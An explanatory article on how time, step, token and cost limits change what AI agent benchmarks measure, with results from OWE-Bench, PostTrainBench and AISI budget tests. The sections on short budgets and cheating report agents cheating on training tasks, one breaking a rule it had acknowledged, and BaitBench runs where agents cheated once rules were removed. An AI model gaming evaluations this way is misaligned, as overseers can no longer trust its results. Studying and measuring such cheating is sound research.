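# How time limits and step limits shape what AI agent evaluations measure

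## What a time limit or step limit does in an agent evaluation

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and act again. Researchers evaluate agents by giving them tasks, such as repairing a program or designing an aircraft, and grading the work. A single attempt at a hard task can take many hours and cost more than $200, and an agent pursuing an approach that won't work may continue until something stops it. So every such evaluation needs a limit on the minutes, actions, tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) or dollars an attempt can use. The limit determines which attempts get to finish, and an agent that has read about it in its instructions may work differently because of it. A short limit and a long one can rank the same models in opposite orders on the same tasks.

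### From the prompt to the grade

A run begins with a prompt that contains the task, the answer format and sometimes a deadline. The harness, which is the software around the model, then runs a loop. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop in which, on each pass, the model receives the whole conversation so far and either writes text or calls a tool, for instance to run a command. The harness executes the call and adds the output to the conversation. The agent can end the loop by submitting its answer through a special tool; otherwise the harness ends it when the budget runs out. A turn is one response by the model. A step is one action, usually a tool call, and a turn may contain several steps or none.

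Grading happens after the run ends. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes a run's transcript from its outcome. An agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A limit can create the opposite mismatch by stopping an agent that has done the work but hasn't yet reported it.

The harness enforces a limit by comparing a running count with a ceiling at certain points in the agent's loop. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), checks token use each time it calls the model (UK AISI, *Setting Limits*). Such checks can't interrupt a response halfway, so runs overshoot a little. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) has 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours, and its harness checks the clock between turns. The runs it stopped went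 over by a median of 4 to 15 seconds, which is negligible in an eight-hour run. When the limits were cut to 1/128 of normal, which is under two minutes for a four-hour task, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used 106% of their time on average. Leaving out the runs that went well over barely changed the two models' scores.

### What each unit holds constant

No unit puts all models on an equal footing, because each one fixes a single quantity and lets the rest move.

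| Unit of the limit | Same for every model | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Real minutes elapsed | Serving speed, tool latency, queues, and so the number of steps |
| Steps or turns | Number of actions or responses | Time, text and work that go into each |
| Tokens | Amount of text, in the model's own units | Tokenizer, time spent running code |
| Money | Spending at a given price list | Prices, discounts, speed |
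| Simulated time | Time inside the test environment | How long the model deliberates between actions |

Wiedmann and colleagues limited wall-clock time. A step in their tasks could be a quick file read or the training of a specialist model, so a step limit would have meant little. A token limit would have restricted only text generation, while running code took most of the time. But a time limit makes speed part of the score. *Can LLMs Test Terminal User Interfaces?* (2026) gave four models 600 seconds per run to find faults in text-based programs. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each made more than 50 model calls and found 24 and 27 unique faults, respectively. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each made fewer than 20 calls and found 18 and 16. Pace presumably depends partly on the model and partly on the servers running it, and a score at 600 seconds can't separate the two effects.

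Some harnesses don't count waiting time toward the limit. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write programs that search code for bugs, excludes time spent queuing for model access and computing power. Inspect offers a similar "working limit", which excludes time spent on retries after a provider rejects a request and on waiting for human approval. The working limit can miss background work, so UK AISI advises evaluators to set a wall-clock limit as well.

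Step and turn limits don't depend on server speed, but agents do very different amounts of work in a step. *ProofCoder* (2026), a paper on agents that prove software correct, rejects a cap on tool calls because it would favour the agents that write proofs in larger pieces. Inspect's message limit counts model responses and tool results as separate messages, so an agent that calls one tool per turn gets about fourteen turns under a limit of 30.

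The same token budget holds different amounts of text for different models, because model families split text into tokens differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers and found that the number of characters per token differed by roughly 20 to 50% between the extremes on most kinds of text, and by 100% on digits and emojis. A developer can also change the tokenizer between versions. *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same input into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as the previous version did. At the upper end of that range, text that fills a 500,000-token cap would have taken about 370,000 tokens in the previous version.

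Evaluators also have to decide which tokens to count. The model rereads the conversation on every turn, so a long run can use many input tokens even if the agent writes little. Inspect counts all tokens by default, but it can be set to count only output, or a weighted sum such as a tenth of the input plus all the output. ProofCoder's main budget is 200,000 non-cached tokens, which excludes text that the provider has already processed and stored. It also has caps of 5 million total tokens and 30 minutes per lemma for unusual cases.

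Cost in dollars comes closest to what a customer cares about, but it depends on the provider's prices and on who gets a discount. Wiedmann and colleagues were billed 59 to 66% less for Claude Sonnet 5 than list prices implied, because the provider charges less for cached text. Models can also rank differently by cost than by tokens. On OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra scored highest at every token count its runs reached, but the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest at every cost from $0.33 to about $50 per attempt. Neither figure includes the hardware the agents used.

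Measuring time in simulation almost eliminates the effect of server speed on an agent's results. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, gives agents a budget of physics simulation steps and at most 150 decisions per episode, with a six-hour wall-clock limit only as a safety stop. These rules also barely penalize slow thinking, though a real robot might not have time for it.

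### The size of the limit, the instructions and the cutoff

The designer of an evaluation has to choose the limit's unit, its size, what to tell the agent about it, and how to grade a run that reaches the cutoff, the point at which the harness ends the run.

The size of the limit alone can change an evaluation's conclusion. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write new test problems that should have a set difficulty for another model. The model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180, though the two conditions also differed in some other respects. Agents can learn how hard a draft is only by running the other model on it, and 45 minutes apparently left little time to do that and adjust the draft. The extra time also reordered the three groups of problems, and the group that scored second-highest at 45 minutes scored highest at 180. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents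 on synthesising clinical evidence, doubled a 40-message cap for the three agents that most often ran into it. It concludes that the ranking under the original cap depends on the budget, and declines to present that ranking as a property of the models.

An agent's instructions may omit the limit or state it as a deadline. A requested duration is different, because it asks the agent to keep working for a given time. Cole and colleagues isolated the effect of a stated deadline with Claude Opus 5.5 on the task of designing an electric aircraft. When the limit and the instructions allowed eight hours instead of four, Opus scored 14.3 points higher (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.7), on a scale where 0 is the starting design and 100 is an estimated ceiling. No run reached its limit in either condition, and 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours, so the cutoff itself did not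 affect the runs. Opus worked faster when its instructions gave it four hours. It used up its twelve test flights in a median of 51 minutes instead of 79, and it submitted after a median of 1.1 hours, with most of its time left. GLM-5.3 did not respond this way on the same task. It worked for about 1.6 hours and scored the same whether its instructions gave it eight hours or sixteen.

Evaluations range from harsh to lenient in how they score runs that reach the limit. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated physical environments, fails any agent that uses up its steps without filing a report, whatever it has accomplished by then. Inspect passes whatever output exists to the grader, but UK AISI notes that such runs are nearly always marked incorrect. OWE-Bench grades the last state of the work, which suits its tasks because a half-optimized program can still be faster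 than the original. Mind2Act World gives unfinished episodes partial credit under task-specific rules.

Wiedmann and colleagues leave unfinished runs unscored and average only the rest, which excludes the 19.3% of their runs that ran out of budget. When they raised the limit from 5 minutes to 20, more of their smallest model's runs finished, but its average score fell by 0.067 on a scale where 1 means matching a specialist model. Some of the drop is a selection effect, because the longer limit let weaker runs finish and enter the average. The drop disappeared among set-ups with at least three finished runs at every limit.

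### Score curves

A score curve, s(x), gives an agent's score when it may spend up to x, where x can be money, tokens or time. METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI agents, uses this notation in a survey of capability metrics. An evaluation with a single limit reports one point on the curve. That point is enough if the curve has reached a plateau, where a larger budget no longer raises the score. If the curve is still rising, METR argues, a good metric has to account for the returns to spending. One option is the inverse, s⁻¹, which gives the spending an agent needs to reach a given score. Another is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent still matches a human who spends the same amount.

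Budget sweeps, such as the UK AI Security Institute's tests at larger token budgets, trace the curve itself. Cole and colleagues ran one over time, with six models at eight limits. Part of the result for four of them, in normalized points:

| Share of the full limit | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 8.1 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 1/32 | 14.7 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 4.9 |
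| 1/8 | 27.6 | 22.1 | 26.6 | 14.4 |
| 1/4 | 32.3 | 34.1 | 32.1 | 21.4 |
| 1/2 | 38.6 | 43.5 | 37.2 | 31.6 |
| Full | 44.2 | 54.6 | 41.2 | 41.6 |

None of the four has reached a plateau. Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on these engineering tasks with an eighth of the time, but Fable 5.2 leads by more than 10 points with the full time.

An invented example shows how curves can cross like this without either agent getting better or worse at the work. Suppose agent A is right 60% of the time. It finishes within 20 minutes in 90% of runs and within 60 minutes in all of them. Agent B is right 85% of the time, but finishes within 20 minutes in only 50% of runs and within 60 minutes in 95%. Suppose also that an unfinished run scores zero and that correctness is independent of finishing time. The expected score is then the chance of being right multiplied by the chance of finishing:

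- At 20 minutes, A scores 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% and B scores 0.85 × 0.50 = 42.5%.
- At 60 minutes, A scores 0.60 × 1.00 = 60% and B scores 0.85 × 0.95 = 80.75%.

The independence assumption is probably false, since hard tasks tend both to take longer and to go wrong more often. Without it, the flip still holds, except that B could tie A at 20 minutes. At that limit, A scores at least 50%, even if every run that times out would have been right, and B scores at most 50%, even if every run that finishes is right. At 60 minutes, B scores at least 80%.

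The grading rule makes more difference. If the evaluator dropped unfinished runs from the average, A would score 60% and B would score 85% at both limits, so B would lead at both. If unfinished runs earned an average credit of c, between 0 and 1, A would score 54 + 10c at 20 minutes and B would score 42.5 + 50c, so B would lead if c were above about 0.29.

### One long run or several separate ones

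Instead of running every task separately at every limit, evaluators can save runs by running the agent once on each task with a large budget and using the log to find the results at lower budgets. METR points out that the two methods are comparable only if the agent's behaviour depends on what has happened so far and not on what it expects to happen later.

*Learning How to Cube* (2026) compares ways of guiding a logic solver. Its timeout stops a run without influencing any decision in it, so the first five minutes of a 30-minute run are the same as a five-minute run. A deadline in an agent's instructions, however, can affect the agent's decisions. Most of the eight-hour Opus runs on the aircraft task ended within four hours, so a four-hour score calculated from their logs would have been close to the eight-hour score. But new runs with a four-hour deadline scored 14.3 points lower.

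The methods sometimes agree. On two other OWE-Bench tasks, concrete buildings and the layout of a program in memory, the final work from half-length runs scored about the same as snapshots taken halfway through full-length runs. Cole and colleagues chose that comparison after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the aircraft experiment.

Step limits can also change how an agent behaves. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) studies agents that look up facts in a memory store, and scores them on whether they answer correctly within a set number of lookups. The original runs had a low step limit. When a run had used exactly two lookups, the researchers repeated it with a limit of six steps and replaced the old result with the new one. For Qwen3-8B, the overall success rate rose by only 1.71 percentage points. But the share of runs that gave a wrong answer within two lookups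 fell from 38.48% to 9.55%, and the share that used more than two lookups rose from zero to 37.65%. The agent had apparently been answering under the tighter limit in cases where it would otherwise have kept searching.

A log may also contain nothing to grade at the earlier point. CheckerBench applies cutoffs of 10 to 50 minutes to existing runs, but it doesn't evaluate intermediate work, and a run still in progress at the cutoff counts as a failure. Its scores at the shorter cutoffs therefore depend on how many agents had finished by then. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) grades the code changes that an agent had made at intermediate points, which shows when a solution first appeared and how much the agent spent afterwards. But it cautions that such comparisons can't replace new runs when an intervention would change what the agent does.

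METR thinks agents and humans should ideally both be told their budget and scoring rule, since anyone would plan differently for a day of work than for a week, but it says the size of the effect in practice is unclear. The aircraft experiment suggests that the effect can be large for one model and close to zero for another, which would make a standard correction hard to apply.

### Speed tests and power tests

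Psychologists who design tests for people distinguish speed tests from power tests. In Harold Gulliksen's classical 1950 definitions, a speed test has questions easy enough for every test taker to answer and a time limit too short for anyone to finish, and the score is the number of questions completed. A power test has questions of increasing difficulty and no time limit, and the score is the number of correct answers. Most real exams fall somewhere in between. *Methods for Measuring Speededness* (Cintron, 2021) defines speededness as the extent to which a time limit alters a test taker's performance, and lists random guessing, unanswered questions and rushed work among its signs. In these terms, speed accounts for much of agent A's win at 20 minutes, and the hour-long version is close to a power test.

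Examiners in human testing commonly use a shortcut: they count the people who don't finish and treat the time limit as harmless if there are only a few. This works fairly well for some agents. The OWE-Bench harness cut off 90% of Astra's runs at the shortest limit and 14% at half the full limit. The shortcut fails badly for Claude Opus 5.5, which submitted on its own after 60 to 75% of whatever time it had. The harness therefore stopped only 1% of its runs at the shortest limit and almost none at longer ones, yet its score rose from 2.3 to 41.6 as the limit grew. Judged by unfinished runs, a two-minute engineering exam would look like a fair power test of Opus, even though it is about as speeded as a test can be by Cintron's definition.

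### Time horizon and running time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the amount of time a human expert needs for tasks on which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. This widely quoted measure is given in hours, but it has little to do with how long the agent runs. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve for the agent's probability of success against human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

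METR's time horizon measures how difficult tasks are by how long they take people. METR explicitly says that a two-hour time horizon does not mean an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions and can often write code in one go. METR doesn't report exact running times because they vary greatly with the provider and the set-up. A slower server would make every run longer but wouldn't change the horizon, as long as the runs still ended within their limits. METR limits both tokens and time, and its staff check whether the model had enough tokens, because too small a budget would lower the horizon as it would any other score.

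## PostTrainBench: ten hours of work with a clock to consult

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ten hours for a job that AI companies assign to teams of engineers. The agent starts with a base model, a language model that can continue a text but hasn't learned to follow instructions. Developers turn base models into assistants through further training, known as post-training. The agent does this training alone, with one narrow goal at a time, such as making a small model as good as possible at school mathematics.

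The agent knows its deadline, can check the remaining time at any point, and may stop early. Many agents stopped with most of their ten hours left. One of them scored 8 points higher under the same limit when a researcher kept telling it to continue.

### The task and its score

The agent works on a machine with one H100, an Nvidia processor (GPU) for training and running AI models. It has internet access but no starter code, training data or suggested settings, so it has to pick a method, find or write training examples, run the training and test the result. It may not train on the target benchmark's test questions or alter the evaluation program, and it may submit only a model it trained from the one it received.

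The four base models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, all small by current standards. The seven target benchmarks are AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), HumanEval (short Python programs), BFCL (calling software functions correctly), and selections from ArenaHard (creative writing) and HealthBench (medical conversations). Each attempt pairs one base model with one benchmark, so a full sweep takes 28 attempts.

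A full sweep of 28 attempts, at up to ten hours each, uses at most 280 GPU-hours. Rank and colleagues assume a rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour, so a sweep costs at most $700 to $840. They ran the leading agents three times, for up to 840 GPU-hours per agent. The agent's own model costs extra, from under $35 to about $910 for what appears to be a full sweep. Some agents use far less GPU time than the limit allows. GPT-5.3 Codex at high reasoning effort stopped after an average of 1 hour 39 minutes, or about 46 GPU-hours per sweep.

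The overall score averages each benchmark over the four base models and then takes a weighted average over the benchmarks. The weight of benchmark *i* is

w_i ∝ 1 / (official_i − base_i),

where base_i is the average score of the untouched base models and official_i is that of the versions their developers post-trained. The base models score 7.5 overall and the official versions 51.1. Under these weights, closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds the same amount, about 6.2 points. The official versions are a demanding reference, since their training took far more computing power than ten hours on one GPU, but their developers also wanted models that were good at many things at once.

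Another AI model checks the code from each attempt for cheating. If it finds any, the attempt gets the untouched base model's score. The PostTrainBench website shows the same score when an agent submits no model or submits one that the evaluation can't run. An agent that runs out of time with nothing saved gets the same score as one caught cheating.

### Planning a long job before a deadline

The prompt tells the agent the maximum number of hours and names a script, `timer.sh`, that reports how many remain. The agent has to decide when to run the script. Nothing in the prompt asks it to use all the time, so this is a stated deadline and not a requested duration. (A separate study, *AgentTime*, sets requested durations of 2 to 30 hours on two of these tasks.)

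Training makes the deadline hard to plan for. A single command may run for hours, depending on the number of examples, the number of passes through them and the speed of the machine. The agent has to estimate this time before it starts, and leave enough time afterwards to test the trained model and fix any problems. The agent is prompted to leave its best model in a folder called `final_model`, so it can limit its risk by putting a working model there early and replacing it only with a better one. It will then still have a model to submit if a later job overruns.

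Rank and colleagues print a condensed log in which Claude Opus 4.5 starts a training job too long for its time limit and then recovers. Its task was to train Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. Opus checked the timer near the start, with 9 hours 59 minutes left, and later launched a job that would make two passes over 203,178 examples. The command timed out after 5 hours 43 minutes, when the job was 38% complete and the progress bar showed an estimated nine hours remaining. The full job needed nearly 15 hours, more than the entire limit, which a short trial run would have shown in minutes.

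Opus then had 3 hours 57 minutes left. It cut the job to a single pass through 20,000 examples, which would have taken about 45 minutes at the first job's pace. That left time to fix the trained model, which wouldn't load until Opus found a missing configuration file. The model got 28.7% of 150 test questions right. With 48 minutes left, Opus trained once more, on 30,000 examples, and reached 37.3%. It finished after 9 hours 20 minutes. If it had begun with the small job, it would have had most of the ten hours for improvements.

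Qwen3 Max managed its time worse. Many of its attempts ended 30 minutes to 3 hours in without a valid model, and its overall score of 7.4 was slightly below the untouched base models' score. Agents can also lose work by finishing too soon. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for its Claude models, can run jobs in the background, and an agent may wrongly assume that they will continue after its last message. Rank and colleagues added a warning to the Claude Code prompt that every process must finish before the agent ends its turn.

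### How much of the ten hours agents used

Most agents stopped well before the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically ended within two to three hours. Opus 4.5 checked the timer regularly. Rank and colleagues report average running times for two OpenAI models at different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much text a model generates to think before it acts:

| Agent | Reasoning effort | Average running time | Score |
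|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Medium | 0 h 53 min | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | High | 1 h 39 min | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Low | 3 h 45 min | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Medium | 4 h 03 min | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | High | 5 h 29 min | 17.2 |

Among agents that shared a harness, those with longer runs tended to score higher. This is weak evidence that the extra time helped, since stronger models may also work for longer. GPT-5.3 Codex gained 4 points when its running time nearly doubled, but it also used 2.8 times as many tokens. GPT-5.1 Codex Max lost 2.5 points when high effort made its runs longer. Rank and colleagues think the score fell because the longer runs overflowed the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and forced it to summarize its earlier work more often.

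PostTrainBench also varied the time limit. With one hour, agents scored about 10 to 12, compared with 7.5 for the base models. Opus 4.5 stopped improving at around five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. The second result is odd because the average GPT-5.1 Codex Max run at medium effort in the table ended after four hours. Perhaps a minority of long runs produced the gain. The longer limit stated in the prompt may also have led the agent to plan more ambitiously, much as Claude Opus 5.5 worked differently on OWE-Bench's aircraft task when its instructions allowed eight hours instead of four.

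Part of the early rise is probably easy to achieve. Base models often fail these benchmarks because they give answers in the wrong format, and a short round of training can fix that. They score 8.5% on GPQA, where random guessing would give 25%. Adding worked examples to the prompt, with no training, raises the base models' overall score from 7.5 to 18.1. Only six of the 22 agent set-ups in the March paper matched or beat that score.

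An agent's score may plateau because the agent has run out of ideas, even when further improvement is possible. Every agent that Rank and colleagues studied relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) and spent its later attempts adjusting the data and settings. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a system of several agents that lists training strategies from research papers and changes one component at a time. The system switched strategy at a rate of 37.5%, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. With GLM-5.2 as the underlying model and the same ten hours, it scored 39.0 and Claude Code scored 31.7, a gain of about 7 points from better use of the time.

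Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit, but the agents often stopped before even ten hours, and the researchers abandoned the experiment. The effect of working longer than ten hours is therefore unknown, because doubling the limit is a poor test of more time if the agents don't use it.

A more direct test came in April 2026. GPT-5.4 had been using only about 1.5 of its ten hours, so Hardik Bhatnagar, one of PostTrainBench's creators, got it to continue with the message "You still have time, keep improving." Its score rose from 20.23 to 28.22, moving it from fourth place to first, according to *One Sentence Pushed GPT-5.4 to the Top of the AI Leaderboard* (2026), an article by the web agency WebEdge based on Bhatnagar's post. The official website lists such results separately as "Reprompted", with a note that someone told the agent to continue each time it stopped early.

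The gain is more than three times the standard deviation of 2.4 points across GPT-5.4's ordinary runs, so it is unlikely to be luck. GPT-5.4 had stopped while it could still improve its models considerably, so its original score measured its judgment about when to stop as well as its skill at training models. The reprompted score is hard to compare fairly with other agents' scores, because most of the agents it overtook were not reprompted, and reprompting contradicts the prompt's statement that there will be no user interaction.

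Software can do the reprompting as well. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 350 records of agents training models, using a supervising program to resume any run that ended early, within its remaining budget. They then trained GLM-5.3 on these records, and its PostTrainBench score with Qwen3-4B as the base model rose from 36.6 to as much as 48.2. The improvement can't be credited to persistence alone, because they kept only successful runs and, for the best result, also masked out poor decisions within them. Some of the training material also overlapped with HumanEval.

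### Results since March 2026

In the original results, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 23.2, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 21.6 and GPT-5.2 with 21.4. Standard deviations across repeated runs were 1 to 2.4 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. Agents sometimes beat the official models on a single target. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, where Google's version scores 67%. In a later version of *PostTrainBench*, for the ICML machine-learning conference, the best agent scored 27.9 overall.

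Scores have risen a good deal since then:

| Results | Base | Leading general-purpose agents | Official | Share of gap closed by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, seven benchmarks, four base models | 7.5 | Claude Opus 4.6: 23.2; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 21.6 | 51.1 | 36% |
| *TrainExplorer*, November 2026, seven benchmarks, four base models | 7.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36.2; Claude Opus 4.8: 32.9 | 51.1 | 66% |
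| Version 1.2, November 2026, six benchmarks, Qwen3-4B only | 15.5 | Claude Fable 5.1: 53.7; GPT-6 Astra: 50.8 | 61.2 | 83% |

The first two rows are roughly comparable, and both had a limit of ten hours on one GPU. The third row comes from leaderboard data that Zheng and colleagues retrieved on November 5. It covers only Qwen3-4B, which is a favourable base model. When Rank and colleagues gave the base models worked examples, Qwen3-4B averaged 31.7 and the other three averaged between 8.9 and 18.5. Fable 5.1's score of 53.7 on Qwen3-4B therefore doesn't mean it would score as high across all four.

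Even so, Fable 5.1 did better than the official Qwen3-4B on creative writing, medical conversations and Python programs, three of the six benchmarks. It was far behind on competition mathematics, with 25.3 against 53.3. Claude Opus 5 scored 39.9 in Claude Code and 50.2 in another harness, Locus, with the same ten hours. That gap is larger than GPT-5.4's gain from reprompting.

Version 1.2 removed BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, and kept the relative weights of the other six. BFCL had a weight of only 7.5%, but it supplied more than a third of Opus 4.6's total gain over the base models, because Opus 4.6 had raised the average BFCL score from 1.5 to 75.9. Recalculated without BFCL, the March results put GPT-5.4 first with about 19.4 and Opus 4.6 second with 18.9. The untouched base models also score about 19.4 when shown worked examples, so on the six remaining benchmarks, ten hours of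 work by the best agents in March achieved no more overall than a better prompt would have.

### Short budgets and cheating

An agent with too little time for honest work may be more likely to cheat. PostTrainBench's figures can't show whether this happens, because they come from attempts with the same ten-hour limit. In the March results, the judge flagged 12 of Opus 4.6's 84 attempts, or 14%. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and cheating, since Opus 4.6 was both the best agent and the one with the most flags. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags.

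Flags also lower the score. Eight of the 12 flags concerned HumanEval, which Opus 4.6 attempted only 12 times. If each flag belonged to a different attempt, two thirds of its HumanEval results were replaced with the base model's score.

About seven hours into one attempt, GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a rule it had acknowledged earlier. Several training runs had failed, and about three hours remained. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of the model's context window by then. If they are right, long runs carry a risk separate from any deadline pressure.

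Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BaitBench*, ran PostTrainBench tasks with several budgets while preparing their own benchmark of cheating. They used the original prompt, a version without the four rules that forbid specific kinds of cheating, and that shorter version with a request to log each experiment:

| Prompt | Target benchmark | Hours | Runs | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
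| Original rules | HumanEval | 2 to 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Four rules removed | HumanEval | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Four rules removed | HumanEval | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Four rules removed | GSM8K | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Four rules removed, logging requested | GSM8K | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The runs with cheating were shorter on average, but this design doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the rules changed along with the hours and two of the four runs under the original rules used a larger base model. The only close match is at two hours with Qwen3-1.7B, where two of the three runs without the rules involved cheating and the single run with them didn't. That comparison suggests the rules made the difference, although one run is very little evidence. Prasad and colleagues also mention that the agents quit at different times, so some of the hours may be how long the agents ran rather than their time limits.

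The runs without the rules show no sign of a trend in cheating as the time budget grows. Agents cheated in two of three runs at two hours, both at four hours and two of three at five. A short budget could still matter, because an agent with two hours had much more to gain from cheating. Honest two-hour runs on Qwen3-1.7B scored 5.5% and 4.3% on HumanEval, while an honest ten-hour run reached 53%.

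The logging result is just as uncertain. If two of the six GSM8K runs were going to involve cheating with or without logging, both would fall in the group without logging one time in five by chance. *BaitBench*'s main experiment is much larger, with 1,258 runs by seven agents on three data-analysis tasks, and its judges found cheating in 57.1% of them. But it compares tasks, dataset sizes and prompts, not time budgets.

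Prasad and colleagues also tried to provoke cheating on a different task, training a small language model from scratch. They told agents that a funding demonstration depended on strong results, reduced the computing budget for each experiment and set targets that the agents couldn't reach. None of these runs showed clear cheating, but Prasad and colleagues don't say how many there were. A smaller budget per experiment is also different from an earlier deadline for the whole job, because the agent can still try again.

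## The UK AI Security Institute's tests at larger token budgets

PostTrainBench's researchers couldn't find out what agents would do with more than ten hours, because most agents quit early. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made quitting harder in its tests of larger token budgets by prompting agents, whenever they submitted an answer, to refine it or try something quite different. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarizes the work and adds results on cybersecurity.

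### Cutting long runs at every budget

The main experiment covered six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Two earlier sets of AISI cybersecurity results, from a very similar set-up, bring the total to seven benchmarks. The budgets ran from 5 to 100 million tokens per run and counted everything the model read or wrote, including the conversation it reread on every turn. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gave agents 100 million tokens per task, counts tokens the same way. It argues that leaving out the reread text would shift a score curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape.

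No model can hold millions of tokens in its context window, so the harness replaced earlier turns with a summary whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. Each agent attempted each task five times without being told whether its answers were right, and five times with a message after each wrong answer. Runs with feedback ended at the first fully correct answer. The harness also stopped any run, with or without feedback, when the tokens ran out or when another model judged that the agent had given the same answer at least three times in a row.

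McFadyen and colleagues print the invitation to continue and the feedback messages, and neither mentions a token budget, so the agents apparently didn't know how much they had. The researchers also didn't run the agents again at lower budgets. They cut the long runs short afterwards. If run *i* first reached its final score s_i after κ_i tokens, its score at a budget of t tokens is

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

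The score curve is the average of S_i(t) over all runs. A run that first solves its task after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at 1 million and a success at 10 million.

An agent that doesn't know its budget can't plan around it, so the first million tokens of a long run should resemble a run capped at 1 million tokens. If the agent knew about the cap, it might behave differently, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on OWE-Bench's aircraft task.

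The scoring is generous because a run succeeds if any of the agent's answers was right, even if the agent had no way of knowing which answer was right and later replaced it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, but their conclusions about larger budgets stayed the same.

### How much the scores rose

To compare their budgets with normal practice, McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many tokens published evaluations usually allow. Some of those evaluations limit time or turns, so the researchers checked how many tokens their own runs had used by the point where such a limit would have applied. The gains below start from the upper end of the usual range and average over the six models:

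| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's cap (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert academic questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
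| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3, on its own point scale |
| AISI's narrow cyber suite | 71 | not estimated | 50 million | not estimated |
| The Last Ones (one long cyber task) | 1 | not estimated | 100 million | not estimated |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, with a spread of 10 to 11 points around each average. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so 11.7 points is about one and a half tasks.

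AISI's post reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens increased performance on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%. It also reports a gain of about 22% for mathematics and academic tasks, citing Humanity's Last Exam at up to 5 million tokens. The post doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The technical paper reports percentage points, but from different starting budgets, so it doesn't contain the 25% figure.

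Its other numbers make it almost certain that the 22% is a relative gain, and the 25% in the same sentence presumably is too. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain from 64,000 to 5 million tokens was 11.9 points, so the part above 1 million can't have added 22 points on average. On FrontierMath, the average rose from about 51% at 1 million tokens to 62.5% at 10 million, a relative increase of 23%. TerminalBench scores averaged 65.7% at 10 million tokens, so a relative gain of 25% would mean a rise of about 13 points, from roughly 53%.

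That is still ten times the 1.3 points in the table, but the two figures start from different token budgets. TerminalBench's own time limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest limit, and most tasks allow far fewer. For a typical task, the comparison that starts at 1 million tokens is probably closer to what the public leaderboard measures. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, evaluators who already allow 250 turns have little to gain from a larger budget.

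Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in the cyber suite only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier post written with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens would therefore raise the success rate about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, but would take 25 times as many additional tokens.

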